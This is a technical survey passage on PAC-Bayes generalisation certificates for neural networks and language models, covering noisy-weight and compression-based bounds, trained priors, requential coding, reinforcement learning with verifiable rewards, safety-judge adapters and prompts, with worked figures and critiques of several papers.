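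### Measuring complexity with singular learning theory

A fast rate is useful only if the complexity grows slowly with the number of examples, n. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, calculate this growth for a Gibbs posterior. With a fast rate, the posterior concentrates on weights with excess risk below about 1/n, so the complexity is roughly −ln of the prior probability of those weights.

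In a regular model with d parameters, the risk rises in every direction away from a single best setting. The prior probability of near-optimal weights then shrinks like n^{−d/2}, so the complexity is (d/2)·ln n. Neural networks are singular models, in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces d/2 with a number ρ, the real log canonical threshold, which measures how quickly the prior probability of near-optimal weights shrinks.

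For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, with independent uniform priors on [−1, 1]. If the excess risk is a² + b², the prior probability that it is below 1/60,000 is 0.0013%, and the negative log of that probability is 11.2 nats. If the model uses only the product ab and the excess risk is (ab)², every point on either axis is optimal. The probability is then 2.7%, or 3.6 nats, and ρ is ½ instead of 1.

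Under a Bernstein-type condition that also allows unbounded losses, Wang and Yang prove that the average excess risk under the Gibbs posterior is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

( ρ ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀ ) / n

where C₀ does not depend on n. For a ReLU network under squared loss, ρ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the trained network is. If the true function has ten inputs, one hidden layer of five units and one output, that network has 61 parameters. Then ρ ln n is at most 336 nats at n = 60,000, even if the trained network has a million weights.

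C₀ can still depend on the size of the trained network. In the paper's other example, which fills in the missing entries of a d₁ × d₂ matrix using a product of two factors with inner dimension H, the proven C₀ grows like H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm. The leading coefficient ρ is at most H(d₁ + d₂)/2, so C₀ can make up most of the bound unless n is enormous. The paper gives no explicit value of C₀ for ReLU networks. The theorem also assumes that the network can compute the true function exactly and that one can sample from the Gibbs posterior, which SGD does not do.

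## Certificates computed by adding noise to the weights

The fast-rate theorems contain quantities that nobody can compute for most networks, such as the constants in the Bernstein condition. The binary KL bound requires only the training error of a stochastic network and the KL divergence of its weight distribution from the prior. With Gaussian noise on the weights, the divergence has an exact formula, and sampling the weights gives an estimate of the training error.

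### The training algorithm

In 2001 John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes certificates for networks with two hidden units. They set the noise on each weight by finding how far they could move it before the training error rose noticeably. This fails for large networks, in which a single weight often has almost no effect on the error. Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent to choose all the noise levels together. Their algorithm has five steps:

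1. Draw random initial weights w₀. The prior is a Gaussian centred on w₀, with the same variance λ for every weight.
2. Train an ordinary network by SGD, starting from w₀.
3. Centre a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. Then use gradient descent on the means, the variances and λ to make the square-root PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible.
4. Draw many networks from the final posterior and average their training errors.
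5. Put this average and the KL divergence into the binary KL bound, and invert it numerically.

Gradient descent cannot minimise the error rate directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every predicted label the same. Step 3 therefore uses a smooth surrogate, the logistic loss divided by ln 2, which is never smaller than the error. Each noisy weight is m + sξ, where m is its mean, s its standard deviation and ξ a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian, so the gradients for m and s follow from the ordinary gradient for the weight. Using the loose square-root form of the bound in the search affects only which posterior is found, because step 5 uses the tighter form.

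The prior must not depend on the sample, but step 3 tunes λ on it. Dziugaite and Roy therefore restrict λ to the values 0.1·e^{−j/100} for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the jth value a share of δ proportional to 1/j². The search begins near j = 370, where this correction adds about 12 nats to the bound's complexity term. Step 4 replaces an average over infinitely many networks with an average over 150,000, which adds about 0.14 percentage points to a training error of 3%.

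The same accounting applies to the choice of learning rate and other settings. Choosing the best certificate among C training runs adds ln C nats to the complexity term. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) note that even 42 million runs would add less than 0.001 nats per example to theirs.

### The first nonvacuous certificates

Dziugaite and Roy applied the algorithm to their two-class MNIST task. The resulting bounds were the first nonvacuous ones for networks with many more weights than training examples. Each holds with probability 96.5%.

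| Hidden layers × units | Weights | KL divergence (nats) | Training error, stochastic network | Test error, stochastic network | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | vacuous |

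Using five times as many weights raised the divergence by only two-thirds. The 471,000-weight network had a divergence of about 0.01 nats per weight.

The trained weights stayed close to the centre of the posterior, which suggests that SGD had already found a wide region of low training error. With random labels, the search had to move the weights considerably, and the divergence was still 3.7 nats per training image. A useful certificate requires a small fraction of one nat per image.

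The certificate is still about five times the test error. Nearly all of the excess comes from the KL divergence, because the prior is centred on random weights that classify no better than chance. A prior closer to the trained network would reduce the divergence.

### Training the prior

The theorem does not allow the prior to be fitted to the training data, though that would be the obvious way to improve it. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, showed that Entropy-SGD, an existing training method that looks for wide regions of low training loss, implicitly minimises a PAC-Bayes bound by adjusting the prior on the training data. It quickly reached zero training error on random labels, where no valid bound could certify good performance.

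They repaired the argument with differential privacy. If replacing one training example barely changes the distribution of the prior, a corrected bound still holds. To draw such a prior, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with Gaussian noise added at every step. The privacy guarantee holds only for the distribution that this process approaches in the long run, so the certificates are valid only if training reached that distribution. The certificates were also loose. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues quote a 2018 follow-up on ten-class MNIST, in which a network with 12% test error had a certificate of 21% and one with 6% test error had a certificate of 65%.

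Splitting the data is simpler. One trains the prior on m of the n examples and computes the bound on the other n − m. The prior is independent of those n − m examples, so the ordinary theorem applies with n − m in place of n. The posterior can still be trained on all n examples. The split lowers the KL divergence, but the bound then divides it by n − m instead of n.

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* gives an example where this trade is unavoidable. A linear classifier learns from 100 examples in one pass, and the t-th example changes the weights in proportion to 1/t. Most input coordinates are noise, which accumulates in the weights. About 98% of the variance of that noise comes from the first 24 examples, because their steps are the largest. A prior fixed in advance cannot depend on this noise, so even the best one, the average posterior Q̄, gives a vacuous linear bound. A prior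 that depends on the first 24 examples gives a bound of about 15% on average, computed on the other 76.

SGD on real networks behaves similarly. The same study trained one network on the full sample and another on only the first part of it. Both runs started from the same weights and at first processed the same examples in the same order. The larger the shared part was, the closer the two sets of final weights were. For MNIST networks, the study centred the posterior on the weights that SGD found and obtained a certificate of about 11%. Longer training loosened the certificate, because the extra steps moved the weights in ways that the run on the first part did not predict.

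### Certificates close to the test error

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues combined trained priors with better training objectives. Their main objective comes from the inequality kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), which is tighter than Pinsker's when the risk p is below 25%. They trained the prior's mean on part of the data, using dropout (randomly switching off units during training) because the prior overfitted easily. They then started the posterior at the prior and minimised the bound. The table gives the best certificate from their three PAC-Bayes objectives. Each certificate holds with probability 96.5%.

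| Dataset and network | Share of data used for the prior | Certificate | Test error, stochastic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 layers | none | 31.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST, fully connected, 3 layers | 50% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | none | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 50% | 1.55% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 15 layers | 50% | 19.5% | 16.9% |
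| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 15 layers | 70% | 16.7% | 14.8% |

The CIFAR-10 network has about 13 million weights and a test error of 14.1% with ordinary training. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* reports a similar result for a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Its certificate was about 23% and its test error about 20%, compared with a test error of 16% for plain SGD. Across the networks in that study, the stochastic network's test error kept falling until the prior had used about 90% of the data.

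In the best runs, the posterior hardly differs from the prior. For the convolutional MNIST network, the divergence is about 3 nats, less than the 9.5 nats of the confidence term ln(2√n/δ). The prior's mean network already had a test error of 1.04%, so the second stage of training added almost nothing, and the certificate is essentially a test of the prior on the 30,000 images it was not trained on. A later section compares such certificates with held-out bounds, which are usually tighter.

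Fitting the posterior more closely to the data lowers the test error but worsens the certificate. On CIFAR-10, with a 9-layer network and half the data used to train the prior, one objective left the test error at 25.4% with a certificate of 29.0%. Another, which penalised the KL divergence less, reduced the test error to 23.1% but raised the certificate to 37.3%. The same trade-off appears on MNIST without a trained prior. Multiplying the KL term by a small factor during training reduced the convolutional network's test error from 5.1% to 3.1% but raised its certificate from 21.7% to 28.2%.

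### Certificates without a trained prior

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, exclude trained priors for this reason. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, using a trained prior amounts to a train-test split with added complexity. They instead tried to improve certificates for priors centred on random weights.

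One of their contributions is a simpler approximation to the inverse of the binary KL divergence. If B is the complexity budget, the divergence plus the logarithmic term divided by n, then

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + B + √( 2R̂(Q)·B )

In the earlier worked example, with a training error of 2% and a budget of 0.1002, this gives a bound of 18.4%. The previous explicit formulas gave 23.9% at best, and exact inversion gives 15.1%. García-Pérez and colleagues also show how to avoid approximations. The exact bound p solves kl(R̂(Q)‖p) = B, so differentiating both sides gives the gradient of p without a formula for p.

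Their other change concerns the surrogate loss in their objectives, which is a bounded version of cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classification). This loss can be much smaller than the error rate. In one MNIST run it was 0.082 when the training error was 30.1%. Using it in the objective therefore gives the KL term too much weight for certifying the error rate. They found that the two losses were roughly proportional during training, so they rescaled the gradient by the observed ratio.

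These changes made training more reliable but did not improve the best result. On MNIST, with the same fully connected architecture as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the exact objective gave 32.5%. Once the weight of the KL term was tuned, all three objectives reached 31.5%, compared with 31.6% in the earlier work. The choice of approximation therefore hardly matters when the weight is well tuned. The remaining obstacle is the KL divergence between a Gaussian centred at random weights and one centred at good weights.

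On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues' best certificate bounded the error at 73.8% for a network with only 9,946 weights, compared with 90% for random guessing. They call their bounds the first nonvacuous ones for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but this is true only for priors that use no data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already certified an error of 16.7% with a prior that used data. With larger networks, the optimiser left the posterior at the prior and the bounds were vacuous. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the KL term, which grows with the number of weights even if the network makes little use of most of them.

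### From the stochastic network to a single network

All of these certificates cover a network that draws new weights for each prediction. People normally deploy one fixed network, such as the one with the posterior's mean weights, which is often more accurate. In the fully connected MNIST experiment with no trained prior, the stochastic network had a test error of 9.2% and the mean network 5.6%. But the 31.6% certificate does not bound the mean network's error, because a low average error over a region does not exclude a high error at its centre.

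A majority vote doubles the bound. The single-draw version of PAC-Bayes, also called a disintegrated bound, avoids this by covering one network h, drawn once from the posterior and kept. This adds little to the complexity term, in which ln(Q(h)/P(h)) replaces the divergence. If the posterior and prior have the same noise level, ln(Q(h)/P(h)) has mean KL(Q‖P) and standard deviation √(2·KL(Q‖P)), which is about 100 nats for a divergence of 5,144.

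The method has two other drawbacks. The guarantee covers the random draw of the weights as well as the sample, so anyone who keeps redrawing until a good network turns up must split δ among the attempts. The certified network also has noise in its weights, which can raise its error. In Dziugaite and Roy's first experiment, the stochastic network had a test error of 3.4%, compared with 1.8% for the network that SGD found.

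Margin bounds do cover the mean network. The margin of an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If noise in the weights rarely changes the scores by much, a low error for the noisy networks implies a low error for the mean network, but the bound must then count every training example with a margin below some threshold as an error. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) note in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* that one such method also leaves a residual term that does not shrink as n grows.

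Their own method starts from an identity. Let w̄ be the mean weights. Then

R(w̄) = R̂(w̄) + [ R(Q) − R̂(Q) ] + Ω,  where Ω = [ R(w̄) − R(Q) ] − [ R̂(w̄) − R̂(Q) ]

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound controls the first bracket. Removing the noise increases the generalisation gap by exactly Ω. If removing it lowers the training loss by 1.5 points and the population loss by 1.4 points, Ω is 0.1 points, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes.

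The Jensen gap is the difference between the loss at the mean and the average loss, so Ω is the generalisation gap of the Jensen gap. For a posterior with noise level σ, Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound Ω by a term proportional to σ/√n plus a term proportional to σ²/√n, both of which vanish as n grows. The first term also increases with the size of the weights and with the sensitivity of the network's outputs to them, measured through first and second derivatives, so the bound is smaller for flatter solutions.

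Small noise makes Ω small but increases the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. If the two share the same σ, halving σ multiplies the divergence by four.

The theorem also requires a loss with bounded slope and curvature. This excludes classification error, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so the guarantee applies only to a smooth loss. The results for neural networks assume that the network is smooth too, so they do not cover ReLU networks, whose activation function has a kink at zero. The general theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it shows how the bound scales but does not by itself give a number for a trained image classifier.

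### The Dirichlet-process certificate

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports much lower certificates without a trained prior. On ten-class MNIST, they are between 8.8% and 10.3% for five networks with 102,000 to 4.2 million weights, and 16.1% for a linear classifier. If these were valid, they would be a large advance on the 31.5% above.

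This approach puts the prior on datasets instead of network weights, using a Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over data distributions. Before any data are observed, its draws vary around a fixed base distribution, here a uniform one. After 60,000 training examples, a draw is a randomly reweighted copy of the training set, with about 0.02% of its weight on synthetic examples from the base distribution. Training a network on each draw turns the prior and posterior over datasets into a prior and posterior over networks.

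The certificate would cover a stochastic predictor, whose error is the average over networks trained on these random reweightings, but not a network trained once on the real dataset. The paper's algorithm estimates the training error by retraining on several draws, but its description of the MNIST experiment mentions only networks trained on the full sample with Adam, a variant of SGD.

The argument then uses the data processing inequality, by which applying the same function to two random quantities cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions. Training is such a function, so the divergence between the two distributions over networks is at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. This step is correct and does not involve the number of weights.

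The next step is incorrect. Vashishtha divides the space of images into 256 cells and computes the divergence between the two processes from the cell probabilities alone. Reducing a dataset to its cell probabilities is also a function, so by the same inequality the result is at most the full divergence. It therefore does not give the upper bound on the divergence between networks that the proof needs. For example, with a single cell, the formula gives zero for every learner.

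The full divergence between the two processes does not help either. It is infinite under a uniform base distribution, because a prior draw almost never puts any weight on a particular training image, while every posterior draw does. The paper incorrectly states that the divergence is finite.

Every certificate in the MNIST table, from the linear classifier's to the largest convolutional network's, is the training error plus 8.70 percentage points. The cells depend on the images and not on the labels, so shuffling the labels would leave the 8.70 points unchanged. Dziugaite and Roy's ordinary network, trained on random two-class labels, had a training error of 0.7% and a test error of 50.8%. Adding 8.7 points to its training error would give a certificate of 9.4%, far below its test error.

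The assumptions about training are a lesser problem. Vashishtha requires the trained weights to be a measurable function of the data distribution, which is a mild technical condition. One proof that training meets this condition assumes the regularised loss is convex in the weights, which is false for neural networks. The other covers only gradient descent with continuous gradients, which excludes ReLU networks. A better proof could probably close these gaps, but the certificates would still be invalid because of the cell calculation.

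The paper also lists PAC-Bayes bounds with split data as vacuous for networks with more than a million weights, but Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues computed non-vacuous CIFAR-10 certificates for a network with 13 million.

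## Certificates computed by compressing the network

Certificates computed from noisy weights cover a stochastic network. A prior that favours short descriptions can certify a fixed network directly.

### A prior over descriptions

Before seeing any data, fix a decoder, a program that turns a string of bits into a network. Let L(h) be the length in bits of the code for network h. The codes must be prefix-free, meaning that no code is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^{−L(h)} then add up to at most 1 over all networks, so they can serve as a prior:

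P(h) = 2^{−L(h)}

If the posterior puts all its weight on h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) = L(h)·ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bit. The bound for countable classes becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The binary KL form works the same way. If every network has a code of 32 bits per weight, the bound is the one that counts weights. A shorter code for the trained network tightens the bound, and the learner can search for that code after training because the bound holds for all codes simultaneously.

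A compressed file is not prefix-free, since a longer file can begin with the same bits. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) therefore put the file's length in front of it, encoded with the Elias delta code. This adds 11 bits to an 80-bit file and 28 bits to a million-bit file. The shortest possible code would give the lowest bound of this kind, but that code is uncomputable. Any code used in practice is at least as long, so its length gives a valid but looser bound.

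Several codes may also produce networks that behave identically, and counting only one of them ignores the prior probability of the others. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) add these probabilities. Suppose three sets of weights are equally likely and two of them give the same loss on every input. Specifying one set takes ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, but specifying the shared behaviour takes only ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. They tested this on all 19,683 matrices of nine weights that can each be −1, 0 or 1, with two levels of precision for the activations. Adding the probabilities reduced the number of bits needed to specify one behaviour from 15.3 to 11.9. Nobody can enumerate the equivalent codes for a whole language model, so they find a subset of them and use fresh inputs to bound the error this introduces. Their bounds for complete models were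 lower than those from lossless compression alone.

### From image classifiers to language models

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) removed many of the weights of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and quantised the rest (rounded them to a few allowed values). They certified that the compressed network's error on ImageNet was at most 96.5%. Guessing among the thousand classes gives an error of 99.9%, so the bound was barely nonvacuous, but it was the first nonvacuous bound for ImageNet.

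Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the network compressible during training. They wrote the weights as

w = w₀ + A·v

where w₀ is the random initialisation, A is a fixed random matrix and v is a short vector. SGD adjusted only v. The decoder can regenerate w₀ and A from a random seed, so the code contains only the quantised entries of v.

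| Dataset | Certificate, prior uses no data | Certificate, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Lotfi and colleagues' 58.2% certificate for CIFAR-10 came three years before García-Pérez and colleagues' 73.8%, so the later result was at most the first nonvacuous one for noisy weights and a prior that uses no data. When Lotfi and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of a randomly initialised one, their certificate fell to 35.1%.

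Two years later, largely the same group certified a language model in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024). A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The group trained GPT-2 in a random subspace combined with LoRA, which changes each weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices. The certified upper bound on its loss was 12.1 bits per token, while guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary gives 15.6.

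### Dependent tokens and unbounded loss

Two features of language modelling break the standard proof. The usual loss is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. The remedy is to mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which has V tokens:

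p_s = (1 − α)·p + α/V

The loss of this smoothed model is at most ln(V/α). With V = 50,257 and α = 0.1, this bound is 13.1 nats. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.11 nats.

Tokens are also not independent, since each depends on those before it. The 2024 bound for GPT-2 counted whole documents as examples, which makes n much smaller than the number of tokens. Later bounds instead define risk as the expected loss on the next token given the training text before it, averaged over all D positions in that text. At each position, the difference between the actual and expected loss has mean zero whatever came before, so the exponential average can be bounded one token at a time without independence. The certificate then bounds the loss on fresh next tokens in the contexts of the training text, which is not quite the loss on new documents.

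Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, proved a bound of this type for the smoothed model:

R_s(h) ≤ R̂(h) + C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C,  with C = ( L(h)·ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ) ) / D

C is the complexity in nats per token, and Σ depends on how much the losses vary around the values the model predicts. K is a finite list of values for a parameter in the proof. The bound multiplies C by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but it multiplies √C, which shrinks more slowly than C, only by the smaller factor Σ + √2.

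### The penalty at four bits per weight

A model with one billion weights, each stored in 4 bits, has a code of 4 billion bits, or 2.77 billion nats. A list K of 1,000 values and δ = 0.01 add only 11.5 nats to this total. The "compute-optimal" ratio, which gives about the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, is 20 training tokens per weight. At that ratio the model has 20 billion training tokens, so C = 0.139 nats per token.

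The term C·ln V is 1.50 nats and √(2C) is 0.53, so the penalty is 2.03 nats plus 0.37Σ. The plain square-root bound for the smoothed loss, with α = 0.1, would have a penalty of 3.46 nats. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats, so a certificate with a penalty near 2 nats can be nonvacuous. It is still loose, because a 2-nat penalty lowers the certified typical probability of the correct token by a factor of more than seven.

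With 4 bits and 20 tokens per weight, C is the same for a model of any size, so a larger model gets a better certificate only through its lower training loss. The gap can shrink only if the number of bits per weight falls as models grow, but quantisation needs at least one bit per weight.

Finzi and colleagues quantised trained models to 4 bits per weight with GPTQ, which limits the change in the models' outputs. Their bounds were the best for compute-optimal language models until July 2026, according to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026).

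### Requential coding

A network's training data also determine its weights, so one can compress the data instead of the weights. In prequential coding, an older method, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each batch of data using the model's current probabilities, which takes −log₂ P(X) bits for a batch X. Both sides then train on that batch, so the receiver ends up with the trained model. The code length doesn't depend on the number of weights, but it includes all the randomness in the data. Each new batch adds its full entropy to the code length, even when the model has nothing left to learn.

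Qiu and colleagues avoid this cost by sending a random batch of the right kind instead of one particular batch. Their scheme has a student, which is the model they compress, and a teacher, which trains on real data. At each step:

1. The sender and the receiver hold identical copies of the student and share a random seed. The seed fixes a long list of candidate batches drawn from the student's own distribution.
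2. The sender selects one candidate, using a rule that makes the selected batch follow the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the position of that candidate in the list.
4. Both sides train their copy of the student on it.

The code for the final student is the sequence of positions, and the receiver never needs the teacher.

Suppose the student considers 1,000 next words equally likely and the teacher considers only 500 of them possible, also equally likely. Half of the student's candidates are then acceptable, so the first acceptable one is, on average, the second in the list. Naming one of the 500 words outright would take 9 bits, but the KL divergence from teacher to student is only 1 bit. In general, the expected code length is at most

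Σₜ [ KLₜ + 2 log₂(1 + KLₜ) + 5.21 ] bits

where KLₜ is the divergence KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ), in bits, between the teacher's and the student's distributions over the batch at step t. For a batch of 1,000 such words, the divergence is 1,000 bits and the other two terms add 25. With the large batches that the experiments used, the code length is practically the sum of the teacher–student divergences. It is also close to the total difference between the student's and the teacher's losses during training.

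Nobody transmits models this way, because the sender would have to search about 2^KL candidates, or 2^1,000 in the example. Computing the length of the code takes only about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. One draws each batch directly from the teacher, trains the student on it and adds up the divergences. A certificate needs the length of an actual code, which can differ from the expected length. Qiu and colleagues prove that the difference becomes small relative to the length in long runs, and estimate it at under 1%, with 99% probability, for a model with 100 million weights.

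Two refinements shorten the code. The first replaces the teacher with a moving average of its recent weights, so that the student doesn't have to follow random fluctuations. The second occasionally resets the teacher to the student's weights and trains it on real data until it regains its previous loss. The new teacher's predictions are usually closer to the student's than the old teacher's were.

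### How the code length scales

Qiu and colleagues first tested the method on transformers with about 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. The data were web text split into characters, greyscale images read pixel by pixel, and web text in GPT-2's vocabulary. Requential coding used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The requential code totalled less than 4 bits per weight on all three datasets, while the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights.

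They then varied the size of the model. Larger models needed shorter codes to reach a given loss, although the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. A larger model learns more from each token, so it needs less guidance from the teacher.

With these codes, the certified bound on the loss for character-level text, using 2 billion training tokens, fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats. With 20 tokens per weight, the certified gap for the largest of these models was 0.26 nats. By the formula of Finzi and colleagues, a gap that small implies a code of at most half a bit per weight, and a code of 4 bits per weight would give a gap of at least 1.16 nats.

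On GPT-2-token text and on images, the bound at 20 tokens per weight also tightened as models grew, and it was tighter than the bound an idealised 4-bit quantisation with no loss of accuracy would give. The number of bits per weight fell roughly as a power of model size. If this trend continued, the certified gap would vanish for very large models, but the fit uses only the five largest models on each dataset, and the models had at most a billion weights.

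The code length also depends on the training data. Models trained for one pass over 5 billion tokens of random or endlessly repeating strings had short codes. Models trained on images had longer codes, and models trained on text had the longest. Storing each weight in 4 bits would give the same code length in every case. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the complexity penalty rose faster than the training loss fell, and the best bound came after about one pass through the data.

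To certify an existing model, one has to train a student on its outputs (distillation), and the certificate covers only the student, which is an approximate copy. Unlike quantisation, the method cannot be applied to finished weights, because the code length depends on the whole training run. The code also never gets shorter, even if the student later forgets what it learned from earlier batches.

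### Pretrained models as priors

Most people now adapt a pretrained model to a task instead of training from scratch. The decoder may contain anything fixed independently of the sample, including a model with billions of weights, so the code only has to describe the change to that model. The resulting prior gives high probability to networks whose difference from the pretrained one takes few bits to describe. The bound therefore doesn't count the pretrained weights, only what the learner learned from the n examples.

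Pretraining on similar data is allowed and makes such a prior useful, but the pretraining data must not include the examples used to compute the bound. If it does, the model may have memorised the answers, and the certificate can be far too low, as with a prior trained on random labels. Lamb and colleagues state this condition and say they know of no overlap between their benchmarks and their models' pretraining data, which is weaker evidence than a check would give. Examples written after pretraining ended would meet the condition automatically.

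The code must also include any choice made by looking at the sample. Choosing the best of K adaptation methods on the sample adds log₂ K bits, rounded up. A prompt adds bits only if it was selected using the sample rather than written in advance.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions and a program checks the answers, for instance by running unit tests on the model's code. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) derives bounds for a model trained this way.

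Language models choose each token at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as part of the input, with a distribution that doesn't depend on the model. Given a question and the random numbers, each model produces exactly one answer, and the usual argument applies. With n questions and k answers to each, the expected accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

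average training reward − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (L·ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Training can use far more capacity than the final compressed model. Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights. They then distilled the large adapter into a much smaller one with 3,984 trainable parameters, each rounded to one of five values. Training the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning gave accuracy bounds that were 15% lower on average.

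| Domain | Training questions | Code length (bits) | Penalty at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

The last column follows from the formula with 64 answers per question. It includes 2.2 points to account for Zhu and colleagues estimating the training reward from 4,096 of the questions. The small adapters kept 84 to 97% of the large ones' accuracy. In each domain, the certified accuracy was 9 to 51% higher than the original model's measured accuracy.

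The certificates depend on the original model not having been trained on these questions. This is doubtful for at least some of the general-knowledge questions, which include questions from MMLU and ARC, public benchmarks that had been online for years before Qwen3.5-4B existed.

### Language-model judges

A language-model judge reads a prompt and a response and decides whether the response is safe. Lamb and colleagues adapted five such judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to four safety benchmarks. Their smallest adapter has one trainable number for each layer. In a judge with 32 layers, storing these numbers at 2 bits each takes 64 bits. A scale is also needed to convert each stored value into a weight. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, but Lamb and colleagues use one scale for the whole network, for a total of 80 bits.

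With the length prefix, the code has 91 bits, or 63 nats. If such a judge made errors on 20% of a sample of 792 examples, the binary KL bound would be about 40%. The measured values for a judge with 1 billion weights are similar:

| Benchmark | Examples | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Content Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
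| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

These certificates use the same examples for training and for the bound, and each holds with 95% probability. The certificates for ordinary LoRA adapters were vacuous on every benchmark, because the adapters' codes were 0.8 million to 28 million bits long even on BeaverTails. Ordinary adapters were more accurate, however, and on BeaverTails their test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points lower than that of the most compressed adapters. Rounding to 2 bits gave the lowest certificates on the two smallest benchmarks. Rounding to 4 bits was better on the two largest, where the bits that 2-bit rounding saved per example did not make up for the accuracy it lost.

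Each certificate applies to responses from one fixed generator with fixed settings. If the generator or the mix of prompts changes, the judge needs a new certificate.

### Prompts

A prompt can adapt a model without changing any weights. The code is then the text of the prompt, and a language model supplies the prior because it gives a probability to any text. Akinwande and colleagues applied this idea to prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, in 2023. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports that the resulting bounds on ImageNet were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

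Madras and colleagues used at most 160 online comments labelled for hate speech. They conditioned the prior on a statement that the prompt was for detecting hate speech, which makes suitable prompts more probable. They then searched for a prompt that minimised the bound and found "Is this hate speech?", which had a complexity term of 17.4 nats and a test error of 11.2%. When they searched for accuracy alone, they found a 30-word prompt with a complexity term of 83.3 nats and a vacuous bound.

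The certificate for the short prompt was 46.8% at 90% confidence. Madras and colleagues computed it with an explicit approximation to the binary KL bound. Inverting the bound exactly, with the same training error of 13.1%, gives about 37%.

### Merged models

Model merging combines several fine-tuned versions of the same network by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The learner chooses only the coefficients, one for each network in the simplest methods, so the complexity doesn't depend on the size of the networks. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, put Gaussian distributions on the coefficients, with variance 0.05 and a prior centred on equal weighting. With seven networks, moving one coefficient from 1/7 to 1/2 adds only 1.3 nats to the KL divergence.

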